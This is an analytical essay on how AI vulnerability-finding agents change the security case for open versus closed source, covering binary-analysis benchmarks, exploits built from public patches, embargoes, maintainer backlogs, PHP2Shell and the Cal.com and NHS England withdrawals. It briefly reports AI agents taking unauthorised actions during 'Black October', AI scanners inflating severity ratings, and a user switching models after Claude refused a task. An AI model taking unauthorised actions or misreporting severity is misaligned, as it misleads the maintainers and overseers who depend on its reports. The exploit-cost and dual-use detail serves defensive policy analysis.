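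Outside researchers (Lee and colleagues) soon reported results from SLYP, an agent they built to read decompiled code and test suspected flaws on a running copy of Windows. It has found 39 zero-days, 23 of which now have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and earned $203,000 in rewards. They also tested it on 20 Windows components containing 64 vulnerable functions. SLYP found all 64, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, Codex, found 61, and the best older analysis tool found at most 35. SLYP started with the kind of flaw to look for and the functions an attacker could reach, so it had less searching to do than an attacker starting from nothing.

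Kim and colleagues gave their agents no such hints. Their benchmark, DeepBinary, covers twelve parts of the Windows kernel as Microsoft shipped it in December 2025. An agent gets the name of one binary, a decompiler, a debugger and a test machine. It must report every flaw it can find and, for each one, supply a program that crashes the kernel. The agent stops after writing three million tokens (word fragments).

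Seven models found 248 flaws for about $26,000, or $105 each, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. GPT-6 Sol found 116 of them at $37 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model with open weights, found only 19, but at $11 each. After further runs with GPT-6 Sol, the total included 146 distinct flaws that still crashed Windows with the September 2026 updates installed.

Only 21 of the 146 flaws might let an attacker take control, while 82 can just crash the machine and 43 can leak information. Three-quarters of the 248 finds were in three components that read disks, where an attacker would typically need someone to open a malicious disk image or plug in a USB drive. But attackers can easily afford to find flaws at a few dollars to a few hundred each, even in Windows, which is not an easy target.

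The improvement has been quick. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) measured how well models could find backdoors in programs without their source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tests.

### The same program with and without its source

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, came closest to measuring λ directly. They gave five AI agents 13 Android apps, and each agent had two hours to produce one working attack. In some runs the agent had only the app as users install it, with the names scrambled, and in others it also had the source code. The agents attacked each app in two ways, from a malicious app on the victim's phone and from a remote account on the app's server. One app has no server, which left 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack. The researchers ran each combination twice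 with the source code and twice without it.

Agents succeeded in 36 of the 125 combinations (28.8%) without the source and 41 (32.8%) with it. The ratio is 1.14, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance. The gap is larger for distinct vulnerabilities, of which agents found 12 without the source and 17 with it, a ratio of 1.4. Seven turned up only in runs with the source and two only in runs without it.

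Several features of the experiment probably make λ look too small:

- All 13 apps are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. Spence and colleagues showed how much this can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out a slightly altered version of a well-known public compression program for about $2, but spent about $31 on a private program that did the same job.
- Each run allowed only one attack, so an agent got no credit for any further flaws that the source revealed.
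- The two Claude agents did equally well with and without the source, but they refused 25% and 42% of their runs. Without them, the success rate rises from 28% to 35%, a ratio of 1.24.
- Android apps usually decompile into more readable code than programs written in C do.

However, the comparison may overstate how much source code helps, because agents had wider internet access in the runs with source.

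λ measures how much harder attackers must work to find each flaw, which can differ greatly from the drop in the number of flaws they find. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol on the Windows binaries with and without Microsoft's published function names. It found 44 flaws without the names, 37% fewer than the average of 70 it found with them. But with the names, it had already found an average of 46 at half the budget. Losing the names therefore roughly doubled the effort needed to find about the same number of flaws.

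That estimate is rough, because it relies on a single run of the version without names. It also isn't λ, because the agent had no source code in either case, and the source would have given it comments and types as well as names. In a separate run without the decompiler, the agent had to examine the program mostly through a debugger and its finds fell by 67%, so its success depended heavily on the decompiler.

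The evidence is compatible with a λ from about 1.1 to 3 for a strong agent and an ordinary binary. The low end comes from the Android comparison. The high end is partly a guess, which starts from the factor of two for names and raises it to allow for everything else that compilation removes. λ would be higher for protected binaries, at least against weaker models.

The answer depends on where λ falls in this range. By the earlier inequality, if λ is 1.1, closing the code helps only if the outside testing the owner loses is less than a tenth of the testing insiders do. If λ is 3, closing the code helps as long as the lost testing is less than twice what insiders do.

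### Hosted services

An outsider attacking a hosted service can't decompile anything. Security testers call testing under these conditions black-box testing. In white-box testing, they know the system's design, source code and settings. *AutoPentest* (2025) describes white-box testing as the better way to find deeper problems, such as logical errors and hidden backdoors. A black-box tester could easily find the clinic's missing check, but could take far longer to find a flaw that depends on an unusual combination of internal settings.

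AI agents are already fairly good at testing software without its source code. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports a test of five open-source agents on 50 known web vulnerabilities. Without hints, the agents identified about half. When the researchers told them what the flaw was, the agents exploited up to 90%. Finding the flaw was therefore the harder step, and it is also the step that source code helps with. Source code would presumably have helped less than being told the flaw, because the agents would still have had to find it.

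Results against real services look similar. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bot that Joseph Thacker and a colleague built over five months. It reportedly found 126 vulnerabilities, 88 of them rated high or critical. The organisations that received the reports accepted or were still assessing 77 of them, and closed 14 as unimportant or not applicable. Somebody else had already reported the other 35 (28%), which suggests that many people are now probing the same services and finding the same flaws.

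The Android experiment partly compares hosted and downloadable software. Without source code, agents attacking from the victim's phone succeeded in 26 of 65 combinations, while agents attacking the server from a remote account succeeded in only 10 of 60. All ten were against the same two apps. The two kinds of attack rely on different flaws, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of hosting alone.

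Even the remote attackers faced fewer obstacles than they would against many real services. They could download and study the app that talked to the server, and nobody was watching for suspicious requests or blocking accounts. Swire's reasoning implies a higher λ for hosted services than for binaries, but nobody seems to have measured it. Schneier makes a related point about "instant software", meaning programs that an AI writes for one person or organisation. He expects outsiders to exploit it less because they generally won't have the code.

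### When only the owner can read the code

The best argument for closing code is that the owner can audit with the source while attackers can't. If λ is 2, the owner's agents find twice as much per dollar as an attacker's. The owner can also fix what its agents find.

Anthropic has added to this advantage by letting Claude Opus 5 search for flaws in source code but not in compiled binaries. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's explanation that searching binaries is more often an attacker's technique. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, a more tightly controlled model. As a side effect of the rule, an attacker can use Opus 5 on an open-source program but not on a closed one, while the closed program's owner can use it on its own source. The protection is limited because attackers can switch to a model with open weights, such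 as the one that found Windows flaws for $11 each. The rule also stops well-meaning outsiders from using Opus 5 to check a closed product, unless they get special access.

Microsoft is the best test of whether owners use this advantage. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. No volunteer project could do that much work in a month. But keeping the source secret had not removed those flaws. Most of them had presumably been in Microsoft's products for some time, and nobody knows how many of them attackers had already found.

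Each fix also gives attackers a clue. Xiao and colleagues paid about $105 per fix to try to build a crash from it, so trying all 1,400 fixes at that rate would cost around $150,000. This estimate is rough because kernel flaws may not be typical, but a government or a large criminal group could easily afford that amount.

Kim and colleagues' results give a better idea of whether Microsoft is keeping up. After nine months of updates, 54 of the 64 finds that might let an attacker take control no longer worked, compared with 84 of the 184 less serious ones. So Microsoft had fixed most of the dangerous flaws, whether it found them itself or other people reported them.

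In the same nine months, Microsoft found and fixed at least 228 flaws in the twelve components, and the agents found only 58 of them. This is what one would expect if having the source gives defenders a real advantage, but Microsoft also had far more staff and money than the $26,000 experiment.

The small overlap is also bad news because it suggests that many flaws remain. The agents found about 128 distinct flaws in the main experiment, so the overlap method estimates a total of roughly 500 in those components, more than twice as many as Microsoft fixed. The true number is probably lower, because Microsoft prioritizes serious flaws and most of the agents' remaining finds are mild, so the two sides were partly looking for different things.

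Closed network appliances have a much worse record. These are the firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar devices that connect an organisation to the internet, and they usually run software that customers can't inspect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg* cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that attacks on vulnerabilities in such devices had increased eightfold in a year. Attackers exploited half of the flaws on or before the day they became public, while the median time to fix them was 30 days. According to the article, over 40% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 affected discontinued products, which will never get a fix.

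The article is an opinion piece that argues against relying on secrecy, and its figures don't show that appliances with public code would have done better. Attackers go after these devices because they face the internet, guard valuable networks and often go months without updates. But Verizon published its report before AI agents were much good at reading binaries, so people were already getting past the secrecy with ordinary tools.

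Spence and colleagues calculate that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that don't release their source. We can't tell whether this is high or low without knowing what share of the world's software those vendors supply.

Microsoft and the appliance makers both keep their source secret, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference in their records. The earlier inequality implies that a vendor that rarely audits its own code gains almost nothing from keeping the source secret, however large λ is. If the vendor stops supporting a product, anything attackers learn from the binary stays useful for as long as customers use the device.

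## Can fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaws?

Fixes often can't reach users in time. AI models can turn a published fix into a working attack in a day or two, and even self-updating browsers usually take longer than that to deliver the fix. In many open-source projects the delay begins earlier, because maintainers receive reports faster than they can repair the flaws. But the two flaws in the web language PHP that caused the biggest scare of 2026 did much less visible damage than many people had feared.

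### Fixes that are public before the release

Open-source maintainers usually reveal a fix before they release it, because they put the change in the public repository for review and automatic testing. The change may then spend days or weeks in a beta version before it reaches an ordinary release. Users can't shorten this wait unless they build the program themselves.

Attempts to exploit a flaw can begin soon after its fix becomes public. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a software library for web servers and clients, in August. Minutes after he opened the fix for public review, his own web server began receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw. The programmer Willison (2026) puts the delay at about ten minutes and concludes that automated programs are monitoring public repositories. The requests don't show whether AI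 wrote them or whether they worked anywhere.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested how far an attacker with little skill could get using published fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, which used GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model had 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It could use only what was public on the day that version was released, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

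GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions for about $1,000 each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline setup. A real attacker would need some of that preparation too, but could reuse it. An attacker who spent $100,000 on preparation and $1,000 on each attack would pay about $3,000 per release over a year of weekly releases.

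Besides flaws revealed by published fixes, every attack on the most recent versions needed an unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder. A criminal who had found it would have kept it secret and used it with the flaws revealed by each new batch of fixes.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Most of Chrome's code is public too, so seeing fixes early doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether such models help attackers more than defenders overall.

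### Can embargoes still buy time?

Under an embargo, whoever finds a flaw usually gives the maintainers a set period, often 90 days, to fix it. The maintainers write the fix in private, sometimes send it early to companies that run or distribute the software, and then publish the fix and the details of the flaw together. This works if nobody leaks the flaw and nobody else finds it in the meantime.

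Linux developers often instead repair a flaw in the public code as quickly as possible, without drawing attention to it or revealing its importance. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) calls this "bugs are bugs" culture. Attackers may not notice the repair because so many other changes go into Linux.

That approach failed in May 2026. A Linux flaw called Copy Fail had just become public, and The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting it. Hyunwoo Kim realised that the first fixes were insufficient and publicly shared another patch the same day, but he explained its importance only to a closed list of Linux security engineers. According to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026), a researcher known as _SiCk saw the change, which others had already noticed, and published the flaw as "Copy Fail 2". The embargo ended within about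 a week.

People could have broken this embargo without AI by reading the changes, but AI makes it easy to check every change as it appears. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a quick test in which three commercial models all identified a security fix from the full record of the change. Given only the changed lines, one model rated it as definitely a security fix, one as probably, and one as probably not. The test ran each model once and included no ordinary changes, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an attacker would have to sort through.

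Hiding the fix as well as its importance avoids that problem, but someone else may still find the flaw. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim did.

Long embargoes made more sense when rediscovery was rare. If 15% of flaws have a second finder within a year, the low end of the estimate by Herr, Schneier and Morris, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 4%. If AI cut the average wait for a second finder to 30 days, that chance would be about 95%, and even a one-week embargo would carry a risk of about 21%. The 30-day figure is only an illustration, and many second finders will report the flaw, as Chen did. But the calculation supports the essay's recommendation of very short embargoes, which are more practical now that AI can speed up repairs too.

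Secrecy can fail with even less information. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find the cohttp flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task. His test was somewhat easier than an attacker's task, because he already knew that there was a flaw and could recognise the right answer. Still, maintainers can give a flaw away by hinting at what an upcoming fix will cover.

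In April, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with AI, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, replied on the oss-sec mailing list that he already treats them as public. He releases each fix at once and leaves unnecessary details out of its description, because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers wait.

Another participant in the oss-sec mailing list discussion objected that whether others can find the same flaw depends on how it was found. If a small model on a desktop computer found it, anyone can probably do the same, but few people can repeat an expensive search by Anthropic. That seems right, though prices fall quickly, and a search that is expensive today may be cheap next year. As a compromise, Stanley decided to remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and to be careful about using public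 AI services to write fixes or announcements during an embargo.

The curl project no longer embargoes low- and medium-severity flaws. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of them only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Embargoes can be short only if maintainers write fixes quickly, and so far maintainers are falling behind. Anthropic's ledger, the best public record, shows that by 2 November maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, but had released fixes for only 629, or 12% of those reported.

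VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck counted ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the 629 include every flaw for which Anthropic knows that the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repair, though it doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products.

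Even the higher count implies slow progress. In May, six weeks after the project began, Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported almost 100 fixes. The total has therefore grown by roughly 100 a month, and at that rate fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take nearly four years. It should take less time than that, because some of the reports are wrong, some describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and many are only weeks old. But Anthropic has more confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

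VulnCheck also reports that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and sees this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. The number may overstate how often that happens, because a duplicate can also repeat one of Anthropic's own reports.

The people who receive vulnerability reports are struggling to handle them. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who in May called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. A security officer at the software company Chainguard said banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix.

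Poorly checked reports add to maintainers' work. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers found that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who can't trust the severity ratings have to read every report to find the urgent ones.

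Cornelißen's own group runs a much smaller AI search. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits this to the group's practice of checking each finding and supplying proof before a maintainer sees it. His group averaged 8 reports per project and Anthropic averaged 7.5, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But he is describing his own service, and his 15 projects may be easier to work with or have had longer to respond.

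A well-staffed project can fix many bugs at once. Mozilla's engineers needed only a single release to fix the 271 Firefox bugs found by Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's Holley arguing that when bugs are cheap to find, attackers lose the long-term advantage of being able to spend months looking for one. That is true only if somebody fixes the bugs defenders find, because a flaw in an unread report is as useful to an attacker as one that no defender has found.

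The number of recorded vulnerabilities has also risen sharply. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue from the start of 2026 to 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November and reported that VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

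Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, doubling the total doubles the number exploited, to about 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. Organisations also have twice as many fixes to consider, and they usually can't tell in advance which ones will matter. The share may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

Attackers have exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general exploitation rate. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but successful defence could also explain the low number, because the finder told the maintainers about the flaws before any attacker knew of them.

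### What did "Black October" damage?

Security experts called a series of incidents in October 2026 "Black October". According to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026), some involved hackers using AI tools, some involved AI agents taking unauthorised actions, and others came from ordinary human error. The incident most relevant to publishing code is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the open-source language used by about 70% of websites.

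Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. In 2024 researchers found several PHP bugs that looked worrying, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the research group Calif used AI to help build working exploits. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline in which another group, Wiz Research, found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of several AI models. By 21 August Wiz had confirmed that an outsider could take over sites running the popular programs Drupal and WordPress.

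The repair took much longer, at 58 days. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP acknowledged the reports four weeks later, and the public fix came out on 21 October. During the embargo, the PHP Foundation sent patches to the biggest web hosts so that much of the web would already have them on the day of the announcement.

The worst fears about PHP2Shell didn't come true. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, though banks in Japan went offline. On 27 October, the security researcher Hunt (2026) wrote in *Weekly Update 527* that there had been no internet-wide outages and that it had taken days to find one breach reliably attributed to PHP2Shell.

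But Amazon had seen attackers exploiting the flaws before the announcement, so the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On 26 October CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaws to its list of those under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix affected systems.

People still disagree about why the damage was small. Whittaker gives much of the credit to the embargo, which largely held, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. Hunt doubts that the response limited the damage, because huge numbers of neglected sites never got attention and would have been easy targets if the flaws had been simple to exploit.

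Hunt's argument is good, but it has two weaknesses. A large host may have patched PHP for a neglected site without its owner doing anything, and the owner of a neglected site is the least likely to notice a break-in. As of 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low damage is reassuring about these two flaws, but it is weak evidence about the next pair, which may be easier to exploit.

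### Getting fixes out faster

None of the main remedies requires a project to close its source. Keeping fixes private until release comes closest, because it withholds a small part of the code for days or weeks.

Ament and colleagues recommend private fixes, and PHP's embargo shows that a large open-source project can manage them. A private fix for the clinic program would have removed the 11 days when attackers could read the change but nobody could install the new version. It wouldn't have helped the clinics that waited until June, because attackers can see what changed from the release. Fewer people can also check a private fix, which matters because first attempts can be incomplete, as the Copy Fail fixes were.

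Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes companies that pool AI findings privately and send the repaired software to paying subscribers or approved members before the public. Saini worries that the security of open-source software will come to depend on commercial subscriptions. The source would still be open, but a volunteer project or small clinic may stay exposed longer than a bank. PHP also gave some companies its patches early, but it chose large hosts whose servers carry many other people's sites.

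Frequent releases shorten the wait for fixes without hiding anything. Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla has moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome also updates every week. Suppose an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from a published fix, fixes are published at random times, and each goes into the next release. Attackers would then have a working exploit for an average of 12 days before the release if releases came every four weeks, and less than two days if they came weekly.

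Weekly releases therefore help a lot, but they don't eliminate the delay before fixes reach users. The six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 attacked came out in under six weeks, so Mozilla was already releasing about once a week. Fixes that go through a beta version also miss the next release. Ament and colleagues want Mozilla and others to move fixes out of beta faster, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

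Faster releases help less with software that other programs contain. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an article that Simson Garfinkel, Josiah Dykstra and others wrote for the computing society ACM. They point out that an application built from many open-source components may need a patch and a new release of each one, in sequence. If a fix has to pass through three components that each release weekly, it could take three weeks to reach the application. Most open-source applications also don't come with a list of their components, so users may not know that a fix applies to them.

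AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them. Google's CodeMender agent, for example, supplied 72 such fixes from April to October 2025, and some of the open-source programs it repaired have millions of lines of code. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that Anthropic's free scanning service now sends a proposed fix with its reports.

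AI-written patches should make a maintainer's job easier, but someone still has to review each one. Human reviewers judged more than a third of the patches from the 2025 competition models to be wrong, even though they had passed every automatic check. Today's models are better, but how much time they save depends on whether maintainers can trust them enough to review their patches less carefully.

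Organisations can be slow to install a fix once it is written. Schneier argues that many wait because they fear an update will break something, and that AI will favour defenders if it can also test updates in a copy of the customer's own system. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but hasn't sped up defence. Yang thinks this imbalance could be temporary if AI learns to install urgent fixes on running websites without interrupting them.

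Money for maintainers would help with human judgement, the step that AI hasn't sped up much. This funding is very unevenly spread. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that it was underfunded and had one full-time staff member, although most of the web runs on its software. Most companies that use open-source code pay nothing towards it.

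Repair work is starting to receive some money and coordination. Poireault counts at least five industry projects to speed up repairs, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell and the Linux Foundation's Akrites, all announced in or shortly before the summer of 2026. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. It is too early to say how many fixes these efforts will produce. Lightwell is meant for Red Hat's business customers, so it may do little for projects those customers don't use.

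Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors from arising. Anthropic's ledger publicly lists 95 catalogue entries, and about two-thirds of them describe such errors. The share across all software is probably lower, because AI agents can confirm memory errors more easily than other flaws.

Rewriting old programs in a safer language takes years and can add new mistakes, so it won't clear the present backlog of reports. Using a safer language makes more sense for new code and for the parts of old programs that handle data from strangers. It wouldn't have stopped the clinic from sending patients each other's letters, because a programmer working in any language can forget to check who is requesting a letter.

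## Does withdrawing source code reduce the risk?

Withdrawing source code probably reduces the risk a little, mostly for code written after the withdrawal. It helps least with old code that other people have already copied. Withdrawal doesn't fix flaws in the code, so the benefit depends on what the owner does with any extra time. Cal.com and NHS England, which made the two best-known withdrawals of 2026, had different kinds of code to protect.

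### Cal.com

Cal.com announced its decision in April, after five years as an open-source company. Pumfleet argued that breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but now anyone can point an AI system at public code and have it search systematically. He added that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities, so a company can't rely on any of them to determine what is secure.

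The point about different products is stronger than it may look. Little overlap between searchers suggests that many flaws remain, and in that case Anderson's example favoured hiding the source.

Pumfleet's main evidence is weaker. He cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in "the BSD kernel". It's FOSS, a Linux news site, pointed out that this was the OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos found, which OpenBSD has already fixed. Defenders therefore found the flaw first, in public code.

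Cal.com closed the production code that runs its hosted service, but left a version called Cal.diy open under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. According to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift in its license*, people who run Cal.diy themselves do so at their own risk.

Pumfleet wrote that the production code had diverged a lot from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that log users in and handle their data. Old copies of the public code should therefore be less useful to an attacker than old copies of most withdrawn programs. But it isn't clear how much the announcement changed what outsiders could read. It's FOSS says the production code had been drifting away from the public code for some time, in which case outsiders may never have seen some of the rewrites. But AlternativeTo says the commercial edition had been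 "source-available", meaning outsiders could read the code but not freely reuse it.

Where Cal.diy and the production code still overlap, an attacker can look for flaws in the public version and try them on the company's servers. If the company fixes a shared flaw in Cal.diy first, it reveals the flaw to attackers while its own service is still vulnerable. If it fixes only the production code, hobbyists who run Cal.diy stay exposed.

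Strix's *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026) argued that closing source code turns away helpful readers and leaves a service just as exposed to attackers, because AI agents can find flaws by using the live service. Strix sells AI agents that test software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In the weeks before publication, it had been reporting vulnerabilities to Cal.com. It gave no details of them because some still needed fixing, so we can't tell whether its agents had needed the source code to find them.

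Pumfleet hoped that Cal.com could return to open source one day, but gave no date and no condition for doing so.

### NHS England

NHS England issued its instruction, SDLC-8, on 29 April. Staff had to make all repositories private by 11 May unless there was an "explicit and exceptional need" to publish them and the Engineering Board had approved publication. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption. They could also share code inside the organisation where they had a legitimate need, according to the full wording, which Eden reproduced in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*.

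A spokesperson told Digital Health News that the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of rapid developments in AI. NHS England may already have been moving away from publishing its code. In December 2025 it had removed its open-source policy pages from its websites, and it described the removal as part of a regular clean-up.

According to HSJ (2026), a trade publication for health managers, the instruction followed a warning from the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that had used its early access to Mythos to find vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the NHS. The lab's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that the flaws could seriously affect public services but were "not unique to the NHS", and that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". If the flaws were in components that other organisations also publish, he was right about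 those flaws, because attackers could still read the components elsewhere. Closing the repositories would hide only which NHS services used them.

Counts of the withdrawn repositories differ widely. In mid-May, Terence Eden, who ran open-technology policy at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, put the number at nearly 200. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) gives a range from nearly 200 to over 850 as of 17 May, depending on the source. An independent listing, *NHS England*, shows 1,287 repositories in total, 371 of them active.

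In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) reported on 23 November that there was no sign of the withdrawals being reversed. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September, and about a third of these organisations' repositories had gone since May. A third of the 1,287 repositories in the independent listing would be about 430, but the comparison is rough because that listing covers more organisations than Näder's count. Some repositories may also have moved or become obsolete for ordinary reasons.

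Much of what government bodies have withdrawn looks harmless. In *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, List (2026) browsed an archive of deleted UK government repositories and found mostly website code, data analysis and odd bits of server software. The missing material includes code for vaccination and screening services, standards that let systems exchange data, and the analysis behind published health statistics. Withdrawing a statistical script prevents few attacks, if any, and stops outsiders from checking how the NHS arrived at a figure.

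### The government's guidance and the replies

On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It said that source code helps attackers most where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow, but that the main dangers are the vulnerabilities themselves and owners' inability to fix them quickly. It cited "user research" for this but gave no figures.

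The Digital Service recommended that public bodies keep code open by default but meet a minimum standard before they publish it. Each repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan and a monitored address for reporting flaws. It must not contain passwords or sensitive details such as internal addresses. The owner must scan automatically for outdated components, set deadlines for fixing serious flaws and be able to show that it meets those deadlines. If nobody maintains the code, the owner should mark it as archived and either shut down any service that still runs on it or find someone to look after that service.

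A department can keep code closed if publication would create "a specific, credible route to harm". It must write a short threat model, keep the exception narrow and renew its approval periodically. Only systems that already meet the minimum standard qualify, so a department with nobody to install fixes can't keep the code closed instead and has to provide the staff or retire the system.

In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, Eden was delighted with the guidance, which he called "brutal". He suggested that the Digital Service should perhaps be able to veto decisions like NHS England's, and he doubted that the closure would be temporary.

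In a brief setting out recommendations from the open-technology organisation OpenUK, Kimmich and John agreed with the guidance but worried that nobody would enforce it. NHS England has a lot of independence from central government's digital rules, and its managers set aside its own open-source policies as soon as they received an alarming briefing. The brief describes a similar weakness in the United States, where the government required software suppliers to declare that they followed secure practices, then dropped the requirement in January 2026.

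Kimmich and John also argued that a decision to close code based on what one restricted model can do will soon be out of date, because downloadable models catch up within months. That doesn't count against closing the code, because hiding the source matters more once many attackers have such a model, unless the model does equally well without the source. The better conclusion is that an owner has a few months to search its own code before many attackers can.

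Saif Abed, who runs a health-security consultancy, defended NHS England's decision as a "sensible temporary step". He expected a published threat assessment and a funded response plan to follow. In September, Kimmich and John were still criticising NHS England for not publishing a threat model.

### Old copies and new code

The most common objection to withdrawal is that copies of the code already exist, which is true for the NHS. Eden says a friend archived all of its repositories, and List describes a public archive of withdrawn government code, so an attacker can still get the code as it stood in May.

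The objection weakens as the code changes. Suppose a program has 100 flaws on the day its owner closes the repository. Each year the owner removes a fifth of the existing flaws, and programmers add 20 new ones in private. After one year the program still has 100 flaws, and 80 of them are also in the old public copy. After three years only about 51 are, and the rest are in code that outsiders have never seen. The public copy would become outdated faster at Cal.com, which rewrote important parts of its program, and more slowly for a program like OpenBSD, where many of the reported flaws were in code already years old.

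Closing the repository can therefore protect future code even if it doesn't protect code already published. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open, disagrees, arguing in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that publication creates better conditions for the security of new code too. The older comparisons of open and closed products don't support a general claim that either is more secure.

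Withholding source code probably protects new code most in a hosted service, where λ should be highest, and less in an app that the owner ships as a binary. A component that other hospitals build into their own systems can't be useful to them if it is kept secret from everyone.

### What outsiders stop reporting

Closing the code also turns away people who would have reported flaws. In these two cases, Harbuz's lab warned NHS England and Strix reported flaws to Cal.com. By the earlier inequality, losing such help matters most when it is large compared with the insiders' own testing. Outside help is likely to be that large for a volunteer project with one popular program, but most of the NHS's inactive repositories probably had few outside testers to lose.

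An owner can also keep some of this help by giving trusted auditors access to the private code, but the owner still loses help from people it would never have thought to invite.

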